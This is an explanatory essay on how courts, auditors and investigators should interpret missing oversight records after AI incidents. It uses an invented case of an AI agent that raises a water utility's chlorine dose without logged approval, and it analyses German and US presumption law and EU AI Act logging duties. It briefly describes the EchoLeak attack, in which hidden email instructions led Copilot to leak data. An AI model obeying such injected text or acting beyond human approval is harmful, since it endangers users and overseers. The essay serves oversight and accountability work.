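# What a Missing Oversight Record Should Imply in AI Incident Investigations

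## Oversight records and the ways they go missing

An oversight record is any record that a person or system checked, tested, approved, monitored or stopped an AI system. Organisations that build and run AI systems constantly produce such records, such as signed approvals, test reports and lines in server logs. When a system causes harm, courts, auditors and safety investigators look for these records and sometimes find a gap, meaning that an expected record is missing. People disagree about what a gap proves, largely because very different events can produce the same gap.

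In this invented case, a town's water utility uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating software and equipment with little step-by-step instruction, to adjust the chlorine dose at its treatment plant in response to sensor readings. At 2.14 one morning the agent raises the dose far above the usual level, and over the next two days several dozen residents fall ill. Company policy requires human approval for dosing changes, but the approval log has no entry for this one.

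### Kinds of record and their holders

The utility is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent. A software company developed the agent, and a cloud provider runs the servers. Each is the record-keeper for part of the evidence, meaning that it controls whether a record is made and how long it is kept.

Most of the technical evidence would come from system logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says a complete activity log would hold the instructions the agent received, any outside information it took in, the model's intermediate reasoning text, and the agent's final actions, all with timestamps and identifiers. It also proposes logging the scaffolding, the code that passes messages between the model and its tools. For the water utility, such a log could show which sensor reading came just before the change and whether the software paused to ask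 for approval. The developer probably holds this log if the agent runs as an online service. The utility holds its own pump logs, and the cloud provider can usually say whether the servers were running.

The deployer holds most records of approvals and overrides. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) classes approvals and overrides as organisational context, along with escalation procedures and post-launch design changes, and argues that investigators need this material alongside the technical logs. The developer usually holds test results and change logs, although a careful utility would also have results from its own acceptance tests. Incident reports can start with anyone, including a resident who phones to complain about the taste of the water.

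Monitoring alerts come from both the utility, which may have an alarm on chlorine levels, and the developer, which may run automatic filters on the model's inputs and outputs, with slower checks afterwards. A missing alert is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of generative AI cloud services, by Yan and colleagues, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents.

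Sidhu and colleagues point out that signals of an incident are scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, so no single organisation sees them all. A gap in one organisation's records therefore doesn't show that the evidence is missing everywhere. The utility's approval log is blank, but the developer's server may have kept a copy of the operator's click. Some facts may also be outside that night's logs. If an engineer gave the agent permission in spring to control the pumps, even a complete record of one night in autumn might not include it.

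### Six states behind a gap

At least six different states of affairs could lie behind the missing entry.

| State | What happened at the utility | Did a human decide on the change? | Did an entry ever exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step not taken | The agent changed the dose and no operator saw the request | No | No |
| Taken but unrecorded | The night operator approved by phone, or clicked "approve" while the logging service was down | Yes | No |
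| Recorded, then lost in routine deletion | A scheduled clean-up erased the entry before anyone asked for it | Yes | Yes |
| Deleted on purpose | A manager erased an entry showing that the operator had refused the change | Yes | Yes |
| Held but not produced | The developer has a copy and has not handed it over | Yes | Yes |
| Never required | An annex to the policy exempts emergency corrections, and this was one | No | No |

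The same events can count as "step not taken" or "never required" depending on the policy, so investigators have to read the whole policy before they call a missing record a gap. A record may also never have been required if the policy calls for approval but not for a written record of it. An operator who approves by phone under such a policy has followed it, even though there is no record.

The states can also overlap or turn into one another. A developer may withhold an entry in March while lawyers argue about confidentiality, then lose it in April when a deletion schedule runs. Backups, sequence numbers and other parties' copies can sometimes show which state applies, but in some cases no evidence can.

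### Two inferences from the same blank

An investigator who distrusts the utility might conclude that nobody approved the change. This is the inference of omission, which treats the gap as evidence that the step was not taken. An equally distrustful investigator might instead draw the inference of unfavourable content, concluding from the gap that an entry existed and would have hurt the utility, perhaps because it showed that the operator approved the dose despite a warning.

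Both conclusions damage the utility, so they are easy to confuse. But they cannot both be true of the same entry, because one requires that nobody made it and the other that somebody did.

The two inferences also need different evidence. The inference of omission depends on how reliably this utility logs the approvals its operators give. If operators often approve by phone at night, the blank is weak evidence that nobody approved. The inference of unfavourable content requires some sign that the entry existed, such as an email that refers to it, and some reason to connect its disappearance with its content. A clean-up script that erases everything older than 30 days gives no such reason, because it removes favourable and unfavourable entries alike.

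Interpretation is more complicated when a whole log is missing rather than a single entry. Suppose a manager deletes the approval log for an entire night because it would have shown that nobody approved anything. The log existed, and it was unfavourable because it contained no approvals. Both inferences are therefore correct, one about the log file and the other about the entry. An investigator who does not specify which record is missing can confuse the two without noticing.

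### How the law handles an unproved step

Suppose the residents sue, and their case depends on showing that no human approved the dose. In most civil litigation they carry the burden of proof, which means they must persuade the court of that fact and lose the point if the court is undecided. They must first meet a lighter burden, the burden of producing evidence, by presenting enough for a court to be able to find in their favour. The blank in the approval log, together with the policy, might well meet that lighter burden but could still fail to persuade the court.

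Under a permitted inference, the judge or jury may conclude from the blank that nobody approved, but need not, even if the utility offers no explanation. Under a presumption, once the residents prove that a required entry is missing, the court must treat the approval as not given. If the presumption is rebuttable, the utility can still disprove it, for example with phone records and the operator's testimony. If it is irrebuttable, no such evidence counts, so an unlogged approval is in effect treated as no approval. In some legal systems, a rebuttable presumption shifts only the burden of producing evidence to the utility, while in others it shifts the burden of proof itself.

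Spoliation is the legal term for destroying, altering or losing evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. The manager who erases an entry after residents have threatened to sue commits spoliation. Unless a statute or regulation already required the record to be kept, a scheduled deletion before anyone knew of the illness is normally not spoliation, because there was not yet a duty to preserve the record.

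Auditors and safety investigators work outside these legal rules. A safety investigator can write "undetermined" and recommend better logging, but a court has to decide between two parties. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes a "proof drill" for supervisors and auditors to use. An organisation has to reconstruct one real AI-influenced decision from its records within a set time, possibly 72 hours to start with. Bouzoukas treats a failure to produce the file as a sign of weak controls, which the organisation should fix and test again, and expressly not as proof of wrongdoing. At the water utility, this approach would lead to an order to repair the approval log, but it would not settle whether anyone approved the change at 2.14.

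### Record duties under the EU AI Act

Whether a blank counts as a gap depends partly on what the law required the record-keeper to keep. The most detailed general rules for AI are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and they apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI used as a safety component in water supply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience, but keeps any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The dosing agent would probably count as high-risk even if its developer had sold it as a way to save chemicals.

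The Act uses the terms "provider" and "deployer". Under the definitions set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. In the water case, that is the software company. Hosting the servers does not by itself make the cloud company a provider in this sense.

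Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can automatically record events over their lifetime. Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* lists three purposes the logs must serve: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and supporting the deployer's own monitoring. Article 19, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page shows. Both duties cover only logs under the party's own control, so the utility would not breach the Act by failing to keep a log that exists only on the developer's servers.

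*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) finds that these provisions would give an investigator less than the word "logging" suggests. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For every other use in Annex III, the provider chooses the level of detail. A European standard on AI logging, which was in public consultation until August 2026, may specify more, but its draft text is not public. Mahale also notes that providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, so a general description of how a system works can be kept twenty times as long as the record of what it did on a given night. When an agent draws on several outside services that each hold their own logs, each party may have only part of the sequence.

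Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident, which includes serious harm to a person's health, to the national authority once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the outer limit as 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is ten days if the system may have caused a death, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, which adds that a provider may file an incomplete first report and supplement it later. The provider must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later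 evaluation of the causes. Under Article 26(5), as reproduced by the compliance site Blue Note Logic, the utility, as the deployer, would have to tell the provider of the incident immediately, and then the authorities.

Few of these duties bind anyone yet. Articles 12, 19 and 26 would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. It set 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date did not move. Mahale therefore treats the duty to investigate as in force since 2 August 2026.

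That may be formally correct and still have little effect. Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are also postponed. A transitional rule exempts systems already on the market before the postponed date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private utility that installed its dosing agent in 2026 and never redesigned it could run it for years without a logging duty under the Act. An investigator would then have to look for a logging duty in water safety law, contracts or the company's own policy.

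### What investigators need and often lack

Public information about AI incidents is seldom enough to establish a cause. The main databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, draw on news articles or voluntary submissions, and Ezell and colleagues found that they lack the activity logs, system details and tool information that a causal analysis needs. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories show that no filter caught the instructions or the outgoing data, but not whether the model mistook the instructions for a genuine request from the user or recognised them as suspect and obeyed anyway. These two failures might call for different repairs. An investigator trying to tell them apart would want the email itself, the intermediate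 prompts, the model's reasoning text and the history of changes to Copilot's defences. Even the reasoning text would have to be interpreted carefully, since it does not always reflect how the model arrived at its action.

For serious cases, Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to have access to the same version of the system with the same settings, so that they can run the incident again. Mahale shows that re-running can mislead. In the test, investigators change one step of an agent's work, hold the later chance events fixed and check whether the outcome changes. In Mahale's simple four-step model, a step that did influence the outcome showed exactly zero effect on about one run in ten, because its direct influence and its influence through a later step cancelled out. Investigators could not tell that step from one that did nothing unless the original record had preserved the random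 draws, which few people would think of as an oversight record.

Organisational records have received less attention. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found a dedicated process for incident response and investigation in about half of them, though the companies may do more internally than they publish. The lack of a common standard for what to monitor or report may matter more, because it leaves investigators without a settled baseline for what should be in the file. Sidhu and colleagues also propose that report forms require reporters to mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. Unlike an empty field, one marked "unknown" at least shows that somebody considered the question.

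Records can also go missing because their retention period has ended. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had zero data retention agreements, under which the company ordinarily stores nothing after processing. Short retention periods protect privacy and reduce storage costs, though Sidhu and colleagues concede that collecting less personal data makes incidents harder to trace. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending it when an investigation needs more time, and storing logs for longer from the start where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. Chlorine dosing seems to be such a setting.

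Suppose the water utility's investigators took five weeks to trace the illness to the dosing change and write to the developer. Under a 30-day default, the prompts and outputs from that night would already have been deleted, along with any trace of an approval that passed through the agent. The lack of an approval record there would be about as probable whether or not an operator had approved the change, so its likelihood ratio would be close to one.

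## The view that an unrecorded step should be presumed not taken

Many people in medicine work by the maxim "if it wasn't documented, it wasn't done". As a legal rule, it is a rebuttable presumption that a required step with no record was not taken, and the record-keeper has the burden of proving that it was.

Adams (2007), in *If It Was Not Charted, It Was Not Done*, describes two ways lawyers use the maxim. They cite a missing entry to prove that a nurse failed to do something, reasoning that she would have charted it if she had. They also use the missing entry to cast doubt on a witness who testifies that something happened. In the water utility case, the residents could use the blank in the approval log to show that nobody approved and, if the night operator swears to having approved by phone, to undermine that testimony.

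### Why put the risk on the record-keeper

The argument for the maxim begins with how little effort it takes to keep a record. A surgeon can dictate a note soon after an operation, and software can easily log a click on "approve". A patient under anaesthetic can't record anything, and neither can a resident who is asleep when the chlorine dose goes up. If nobody can establish what happened, it seems fairer for the party that could have prevented the uncertainty to bear the loss.

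Injured people also have little chance of reconstructing events afterwards. They usually need an expert to do it, and according to Bayerisches Ärzteblatt's *Der „interessante Fall“ aus der Gutachterstelle* (2018), the medical record is ultimately the only basis on which an expert can retrace a treatment and judge whether the doctor carried it out properly. Without this presumption, a hospital could be safer from a lawsuit if it kept no notes than if it honestly recorded a mistake.

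The keeper's staff can still testify, but they do so years later and with a stake in the result. Their recollections can shift in their own favour even if nobody lies. In a German case reprinted in UV Recht & Reha Aktuell (2015), a heart patient in intensive care needed resuscitation in August 2002, suffered brain damage from lack of oxygen and died a month later. Two days after the emergency, his nurse and her shift leader wrote a report that put the nurse's call for help at 22.48. That time suggested she had left him alone for much longer than the three minutes the court's expert considered tolerable. In court they described a short absence. The appeal court believed them and accepted that the report, which they said they had written from memory, could have the times wrong.

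The argument that recording a step takes little effort is weaker in emergencies. A team resuscitating a patient has little time to take notes, and an operator dealing with three alarms may approve a change by phone and forget to log it. A supporter of the maxim could reply that staff can write the note an hour later, but by then they may have forgotten some of what they did.

### The German rule, element by element

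Germany put the maxim into its Civil Code in 2013, in the sections on contracts for medical treatment. JUS Letter (2013) quotes the explanation of the bill, in which the government said that existing law, including court decisions on medical liability, already covered all the duties in these sections.

Section 630f, in the English translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, requires whoever provides the treatment to keep a file, on paper or electronically, and to make entries close in time to the treatment. The file must cover every measure that matters medically for current and future treatment, together with its results. Examples include examinations, findings, therapies, procedures and consent. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original visible and date the change. The provider must keep the file for ten years after treatment ends, unless other rules set a different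 period.

Under Section 630h(3), an unrecorded measure is presumed not taken only if it was both medically required and essential ("major" in the official translation). Bayerisches Ärzteblatt links this limit to the purpose of the file, which is to let another doctor continue the treatment competently. A doctor therefore doesn't have to record every trivial act, and leaving one out of the file raises no presumption that it wasn't done.

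Under German law, the presumption in section 630h(3) applies whether the provider never recorded the measure and its result or failed to keep the file for the required ten years. It does not apply if a hospital lawfully destroys the file after that period.

When these conditions hold, the court must presume that the provider did not carry out the measure. The provider can rebut this, for example by calling witnesses, but it bears the burden of proof. The presumption covers only whether the measure was carried out. Poor documentation is not in itself a treatment error, as Bayerisches Ärzteblatt notes, so a patient who complains only of poor documentation has no claim. The patient still has to show that omitting the measure was an error and, in general, that the error caused harm.

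Bayerisches Ärzteblatt reports a case from the Bavarian medical association's expert panel that shows how a single missing entry can still have serious consequences. During robot-assisted surgery to remove a kidney tumour, a clamp injured the renal artery and the surgeon stitched it. The panel's expert considered the injury a typical complication and found no fault. But the file did not record whether anyone had then checked the blood flow to the kidney, which the expert thought clearly had to be documented. Six days later, a scan showed that a clot in the artery had destroyed almost the whole kidney. The panel presumed that nobody had made the check. A separate German rule on missing test findings then shifted the burden of proof on causation to the clinic, which could not meet it. The article concedes that such a result is bitter for a doctor who did the right thing but forgot to write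 it down.

### Why "we always do that" did not rebut the presumption

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided the heart surgery case in November 2014 (VI ZR 76/13). Part of the dispute concerned a blood test that showed a very high level of carbon dioxide. The court's expert thought the patient might have gone ten to fifteen minutes without breathing, or breathed too weakly for some time, which would suggest that the nurse had been away too long. The other possible cause was sodium bicarbonate, a drug the team might have given during the resuscitation.

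The file had no entry for sodium bicarbonate. The appeal court still thought the team might have used it, because the head of heart surgery said its use was routine in his department. The expert agreed and suspected that staff often fail to record it. The file had other gaps too, which made one more omission easier to believe.

The Federal Court of Justice rejected this reasoning. According to UV Recht & Reha Aktuell, it held that the presumption still applies even if doctors sometimes neglect their duty to document or the file as a whole is patchy. If the team had a duty to record the drug, the court had to presume that nobody gave it, which ruled out the hospital's innocent explanation for the blood test. The lower court had not clearly decided whether that duty existed, so the Federal Court assumed for the appeal that it did. It sent the case back for a new hearing, partly for this reason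 and partly because the appeal court had ignored a private expert's contrary opinion on when the brain damage occurred.

Here the family needed the presumption to stop the hospital from relying on an act it had not recorded, a use the maxim doesn't obviously suggest. They did not have to show that leaving out the drug was a mistake. The hospital's position was also weak on the facts, since it had mentioned the drug only after the expert raised the possibility, and even then had never definitely said that anyone gave it.

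The ruling is hard to defend as an estimate of what probably happened. If a team nearly always gives a drug but often forgets to record it, the capture rate (the share of steps taken that leave a record) is low, and a blank is weak evidence that the patient didn't receive the drug. The appeal court reasoned roughly this way, with some justification. But its approach would help careless record-keepers most, because a hospital with many gaps in its records could use them to excuse the one that mattered.

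German courts are more cautious about presuming the converse, that a recorded step was taken. *Beweisrechtliche Bedeutung der Behandlungsdokumentation* (Cramer, 2025) summarises a December 2023 judgment, VI ZR 108/21, about a birth in which the baby's heart tracing was abnormal for hours before an emergency caesarean. The midwife wrote that she had shown the tracing to a junior doctor at 19.10, but the junior doctor's notes mention no such conversation. The Federal Court of Justice held that a proper paper record, made promptly and free of contradictions or signs of alteration, counts as evidence for the side that provided the treatment. The other side need only raise lasting doubt about it, not disprove it. An entry that damages a colleague lacks this weight against that colleague if its author may have written it to reduce their own liability.

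### *Valcin* and the missing operative note

Florida's courts developed a broader presumption. Gregoria Valcin had surgery at Jackson Memorial Hospital in Miami to block her fallopian tubes. A year and a half later, a pregnancy outside her womb ruptured and nearly killed her. She sued, claiming among other things that the surgeon had operated negligently. An operative note normally describes a procedure almost cut by cut, but it was unclear whether the hospital had an adequate note of her operation, or any at all. Her only medical witness could not say whether the surgeon had met accepted standards.

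*Public Health Trust of Dade County v. Valcin* (Florida Supreme Court, 1987) describes and partly rejects a two-level rule that the intermediate appeal court had devised for such cases. The hospital first had to prove that nobody had deliberately failed to make or keep the note. If it succeeded, the court would presume that the surgeon had been negligent, and the hospital could try to prove otherwise. If it failed, the hospital could not rebut the presumption, and Valcin won on liability.

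The Florida Supreme Court struck down the irrebuttable version of the presumption because it violated due process by giving the hospital no opportunity to show that the operation had been done properly. The court also considered it unnecessary, since judges could already impose a range of sanctions on parties who deliberately interfere with evidence, and a jury could infer from such conduct that the records would have indicated negligence.

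The court kept the rebuttable presumption but attached two preconditions. The patient must satisfy the judge that the missing record hinders her from making a prima facie case, meaning one with enough evidence to go forward. In a claim that a doctor failed to explain the risks of surgery, for example, a missing operative note may make no difference. The record must also be missing or inadequate because the party required to keep it was negligent.

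The justices then had to decide how strong the presumption should be. Some presumptions vanish as soon as the other side produces credible evidence against them. Justice Adkins explained in *Valcin* (1987) that such a presumption would have done little for the patient, because the surgeon and staff would testify, from selective memory, that the operation had gone normally. The presumption would then disappear without the jury hearing of it, and the patient would again have nothing to set against their account. The court therefore chose a presumption that shifts the burden of proof and stays in force until the jury is persuaded that the surgeon was not negligent. The opinion is not entirely consistent, because its closing instructions again refer to shifting the burden of producing evidence, which is lighter.

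Adkins also concedes in the opinion that a missing note, however suspicious, would not by itself support a logical inference that the surgeon operated negligently. A careful surgeon can be bad at paperwork. The presumption exists to put the two sides on a more equal footing and to encourage hospitals to keep adequate notes. It goes further than the German rule, which presumes only that an unrecorded measure was not taken, because the court in *Valcin* presumed from the lack of an adequate note that the surgery itself was negligent.

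Florida's later jury instructions made the reasoning harder to follow. Under an older version posted by the legal-forms seller Forms Workflow, jurors must presume that the missing record "contained evidence of negligence" unless the defendant proves otherwise. This presumes that the record's content was unfavourable, but the instruction also covers records the defendant never made, which had no content.

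### *Sweet* and the lost nursing records

Alaska adopted the *Valcin* approach in a case where the records had certainly existed. Jacob Sweet was nine days old when Providence Hospital in Anchorage admitted him with an infection after circumcision. Just over a day later, he had a prolonged seizure, and he was left with severe brain damage. The nursing records for the day before the seizure then went missing. According to *Sweet v. Sisters of Providence in Washington* (Supreme Court of Alaska, 1995), these were the nurses' narrative notes, the medication sheet, the chart of temperature, pulse and other measurements, and the flow sheet on feeding and appetite. Doctors' notes, laboratory results and the intensive care records survived.

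The lost pages covered the hours the parties disagreed about most. Jacob's parents said that he had repeated stiffening spells all day, that they reported them several times, and that a nurse turned down the alarm on his breathing monitor because it was disturbing other patients. They also said that his drip had stopped working and that the nurse left it off for at least an hour and a half. The paediatrician remembered fewer warnings and denied receiving a call at seven that evening about possible seizures.

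The trial judge shifted the burden of proof to the hospital on whether it had been negligent, but left the parents to prove that any negligence caused the brain damage. The Supreme Court of Alaska held that he should have shifted the burden on both questions. When missing notes make it hard to show what the nurses failed to do, it is just as hard to show whether that failure caused the injuries. The jury should have presumed that the hospital was negligent and that its negligence caused the injuries, unless the jury found that the hospital had an excuse for losing the records.

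The error did not change the result. Although the hospital bore the burden of proof and the nursing records were gone, the jury found that it had proved it was not negligent, so the jury never reached the question of causation. In this trial, at least, the presumption did not decide the case in advance, as critics of the maxim often worry it will. But a hospital with several staff witnesses and surviving doctors' notes is probably better able to rebut a presumption than a lone night operator.

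The court also declined to let the parents sue separately for the negligent loss of the records, because it considered shifting the burden a sufficient remedy. It found too little evidence that anyone had lost or destroyed the records to obstruct the lawsuit.

### Evidence of usual practice

The US Federal Rules of Evidence allow evidence of a person's habit or an organisation's routine to prove what they did on a particular occasion, even without an eyewitness. A witness who doesn't remember the occasion can therefore help to establish an unrecorded step by describing the usual practice, which conflicts with a strict presumption that unrecorded steps were not taken.

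*Sweet* also contained such evidence. Jacob's parents said that nobody had told them they could refuse the circumcision. His mother had signed a small permit card, but the file contained no signed consent of the kind a state regulation on surgery required. Neither doctor remembered the conversation, but both testified that they would certainly have discussed the risks because that was their usual practice with newborn boys. The jury found for the doctors. The Supreme Court of Alaska sent this part of the case back because the trial judge had dismissed the regulation as obscure without holding a hearing. The court added that if the regulation did set the standard of care, the shift in the burden of proof would apply to consent records that the hospital should have created. Evidence of habit might then still be admissible, but it would have to be strong enough to meet the burden of proof.

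In *Anesthesiology Care Consultants v. Kretzer* (Florida District Court of Appeal, 2001), the maxim helped the side that kept the records. A girl's family claimed that staff had injured her jaw while giving anaesthesia for sinus surgery. The nurse anaesthetist did not remember the operation, but she testified that she would have noted any problem, and the notes showed none. The family argued that the notes were inadequate because they mentioned no injury. This argument is circular, and the appeal court found no evidence for it. The evidence showed shortcomings only in the recovery notes, which were the surgical centre's responsibility. The court held that the trial judge should not have applied the *Valcin* presumption against the anaesthesia practice.

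Evidence of a routine is probably most useful when the practice hardly varies and someone can check it. A doctor's statement that "I always explain the risks" is difficult to test. A software log showing that an operator answered each of the last 400 approval requests within five minutes is much stronger evidence that the operator answered request 401, although it does not show whether that request reached the operator.

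### Two rules outside medicine

US employment law has used a related rule since 1946, when the Supreme Court decided *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery*. Workers at a Michigan pottery said their pay left out time spent walking to their workplaces and getting ready to start. Federal law required the company to record their hours. The court held that when such records are inadequate, workers must first prove that they did some unpaid work, and can then show how much by reasonable inference. The employer must then give evidence of the exact amount of work or show why the inference is unreasonable. If it does neither, the court may award an approximate sum. A year later, Congress ended the right to be paid for most walking time, but courts still apply the rule on proof.

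These workers would have lost under a literal reading of the medical maxim, because nobody had documented their extra minutes. The Mt. Clemens rule lets a court find that something unrecorded did happen. As in the medical cases, the party with a duty to keep records bears the consequences of keeping them badly. The rule is more cautious than the German presumption, because missing records help to settle the amount of unpaid work only after the workers have proved that they did some.

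AS 1215, the US standard on audit documentation for auditors of public companies, is stricter about rebutting the presumption. It was issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates those auditors. If a document is found to be missing after the audit file is complete, and its absence suggests that the team may have skipped a procedure, the auditor must determine whether the team did sufficient work and, if so, demonstrate it with persuasive other evidence. An oral explanation alone is not enough, although it can help clarify other written evidence.

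An audit file is similar to an AI oversight record because both are professionals' records of their own checks. Under AS 1215, an auditor who clearly remembers testing an account but has no other evidence of the test has not met the standard. A German doctor who remembered an unrecorded step could still rebut the presumption by convincing the judge. The auditing rule's strictness is easier to accept in a professional standard, where the immediate question is whether the audit work was adequate, than in a trial that may end with one party paying for another's injuries.

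### Applying the rule to the water utility

Company policy required approval for the dosing change, and a dose far above the usual level would surely count as essential, though a routine adjustment of one or two per cent might not. A duty to record is harder to find. Section 630f is a statutory duty that doctors owe to their patients, and the utility may have no equivalent. The EU AI Act's logging rules don't apply yet, and they might not cover an approval by phone even when they do. A duty could still come from water safety law or an operating permit. If the only source is a company policy that requires approval but not a written record, a court would have no basis for the presumption under the German model.

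The Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal dealt with this problem outside medicine in *American Hospitality Management, etc. v. Hettiger, III* (2005). A repairman fell from a hotel's ladder, and the hotel destroyed the ladder the same day. The trial judge told the jury to presume that the ladder was defective and had caused the fall. The appeal court ordered a new trial, explaining that the *Valcin* presumption rested partly on health care providers' unique duties regarding patients' records, and that a hotel has no such duties regarding its ladders. At most, the repairman might obtain an instruction allowing, but not requiring, the jury to draw an inference against the hotel.

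Florida has since adopted a general instruction that can shift the burden of proof in other civil cases. The notes in *In re Standard Jury Instructions in Civil Cases-Report No. 15-01* limit it to cases where the judge has found a duty to maintain or preserve the missing evidence and is satisfied that its absence hinders the other side. The instruction would therefore probably not apply to an approval log that the utility started voluntarily. The residents could still argue that the blank entry makes it less likely that approval was given, and the jury could agree, but the burden of proof would not shift to the utility.

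Suppose, however, that a permit did require the utility to log every approval. Under a rule like Germany's, the court would presume that no human approved the change, but the residents would still have to show that a competent operator would have refused it and that the dose made them ill. Under *Sweet*, the court could presume both negligence and causation, but only after the residents showed that the missing entry hindered their case. That might be difficult, because if the pump logs show a dangerous dose, an expert can say so without seeing the approval log. The missing entry would matter more if the residents claimed that the utility had let the agent run without supervision.

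The utility's blank log would not normally create a presumption against the developer. In *Kretzer*, the Florida court likewise refused to hold one party responsible for notes that another had to keep. If the developer produced a server record showing that the operator clicked "approve", the record would help the utility show that approval took place, but it would also shift the blame for the dose onto the utility's operator. A court following the German judgment of 2023 would want to know whether the developer's interest in avoiding liability had affected that record.

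An operator who says "I always check the sensor before I approve" would probably not rebut the German presumption. An operator who specifically remembers approving this change might, especially if the phone company's records showed a call at 2.13. Under a rule modelled on AS 1215, that memory would not be enough without the call record.

Applying the presumption to voluntary logs would also put the utilities that keep them at a disadvantage. A utility that chose to log approvals and missed one would have to prove that the approval took place, while a utility that logged nothing would not, because nobody would expect an entry. Supporters of the presumption can avoid this by requiring both utilities to record approvals before anyone draws conclusions from a missing entry.

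## The view that only blameworthy gaps should count

German law applies the same presumption to a hospital that forgot to record a measure as to one that tore the page out of the file. Many judges, particularly in US federal courts, would treat the two hospitals differently. They think a gap should count against the record's keeper only if the keeper was to blame for it, and that the heaviest consequences should require bad intent. The usual consequence is an adverse inference, in which the court infers that the missing record was unfavourable to its keeper. This inference makes sense only if the record once existed.

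### Why fault should matter

If a manager at the water utility hears that residents plan to sue and then erases one entry from the approval log, the manager probably saw something in that entry worth hiding. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, reasoned this way in *Nation-Wide Check Corp. v. Forest Hills Distributors* (1982). He wrote that someone who knows a document matters to a lawsuit and destroys it is more likely to have felt threatened by it than someone who keeps it.

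An accidental loss, such as a disk failure, gives no evidence about what the log contained. An adverse inference could leave the residents better off than if the log had survived, because the log might have shown an operator carefully checking the sensor before approving the dose.

Breyer also saw the inference as a penalty, which puts the risk of a wrong judgment on the party that wrongfully created that risk. A penalty can't prevent a flood from destroying records, but it could make people more careful with their backups, which is roughly why some courts penalise negligence as well.

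Penalising every loss would be expensive. A company can't know in advance which records a future opponent will want, so if any missing record could lose it a lawsuit, the safe policy is to keep everything. The committee that drafted the current federal rule thought this was already happening. Its note, reproduced on the e-Discovery Team site, describes exponential growth in electronic information and excessive spending by litigants who feared sanctions. AI agents that log every sensor reading and every step of their reasoning add to the volume. Keeping everything also leaves the conversations of people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit on a server, where a hacker could steal them or another litigant could demand them.

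The argument is weaker when an apparent accident is related to what the record contained. Staff may take less care of an embarrassing file because nobody wants to open it again. A person who destroys evidence can often destroy the evidence of their motive too, so a rule that requires proof of intent will excuse some people who acted deliberately. Supporters of the rule have to accept some of these mistakes to avoid punishing honest accidents.

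### Rule 37(e) as a decision procedure

US federal courts apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure when a party to a lawsuit has lost electronic information. The 2006 version generally barred sanctions under those rules for losses caused by the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system, but appeal courts still disagreed about how much fault justified a sanction. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal Judicature, reports that five federal circuits had accepted negligence as enough for an adverse inference in at least some circumstances. The amended rule, in force since 1 December 2015, requires intent for such an inference.

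A judge can work through the rule as a series of questions.

| Question | At the water utility | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Did electronic information exist that has since gone? | Yes, if an operator's click created an entry and someone or something erased it | Rule 37(e) does not apply |
| Did the utility have a duty to preserve it for this lawsuit? | Yes, if the utility could already foresee the lawsuit | No measures under the rule |
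| Did it disappear because the utility failed to take reasonable steps? | Yes, if nobody switched off the clean-up script | No measures under the rule |
| Is it impossible to restore or replace? | Not if the developer's server has a copy | No measures under the rule |
| Did the loss prejudice the residents? | Probably, if nothing else shows whether an operator saw the request | No measures to cure prejudice |
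| Did the utility intend to deprive the residents of the information? | Yes, if the manager erased it to keep it from them | No adverse inference or default judgment |

The duty to preserve in the second question comes from common law. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that Rule 37(e) leaves that duty in place and creates none of its own. The duty normally begins when a party can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. For the utility, this might be the day it connected dozens of illnesses with the dosing change, even if no lawyer had written to it yet. A separate regulation requiring the utility to keep its logs would not settle whether it had this duty because, according to the committee's note, such a regulation may serve purposes unrelated to the lawsuit.

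Under the third question, care need only be reasonable, not perfect. A utility that told its engineers to suspend automatic deletion and kept a backup has probably done enough, even if a flood destroys both copies. Under the fourth, the residents may have to try other sources, such as the phone company or the developer, before the judge addresses the loss.

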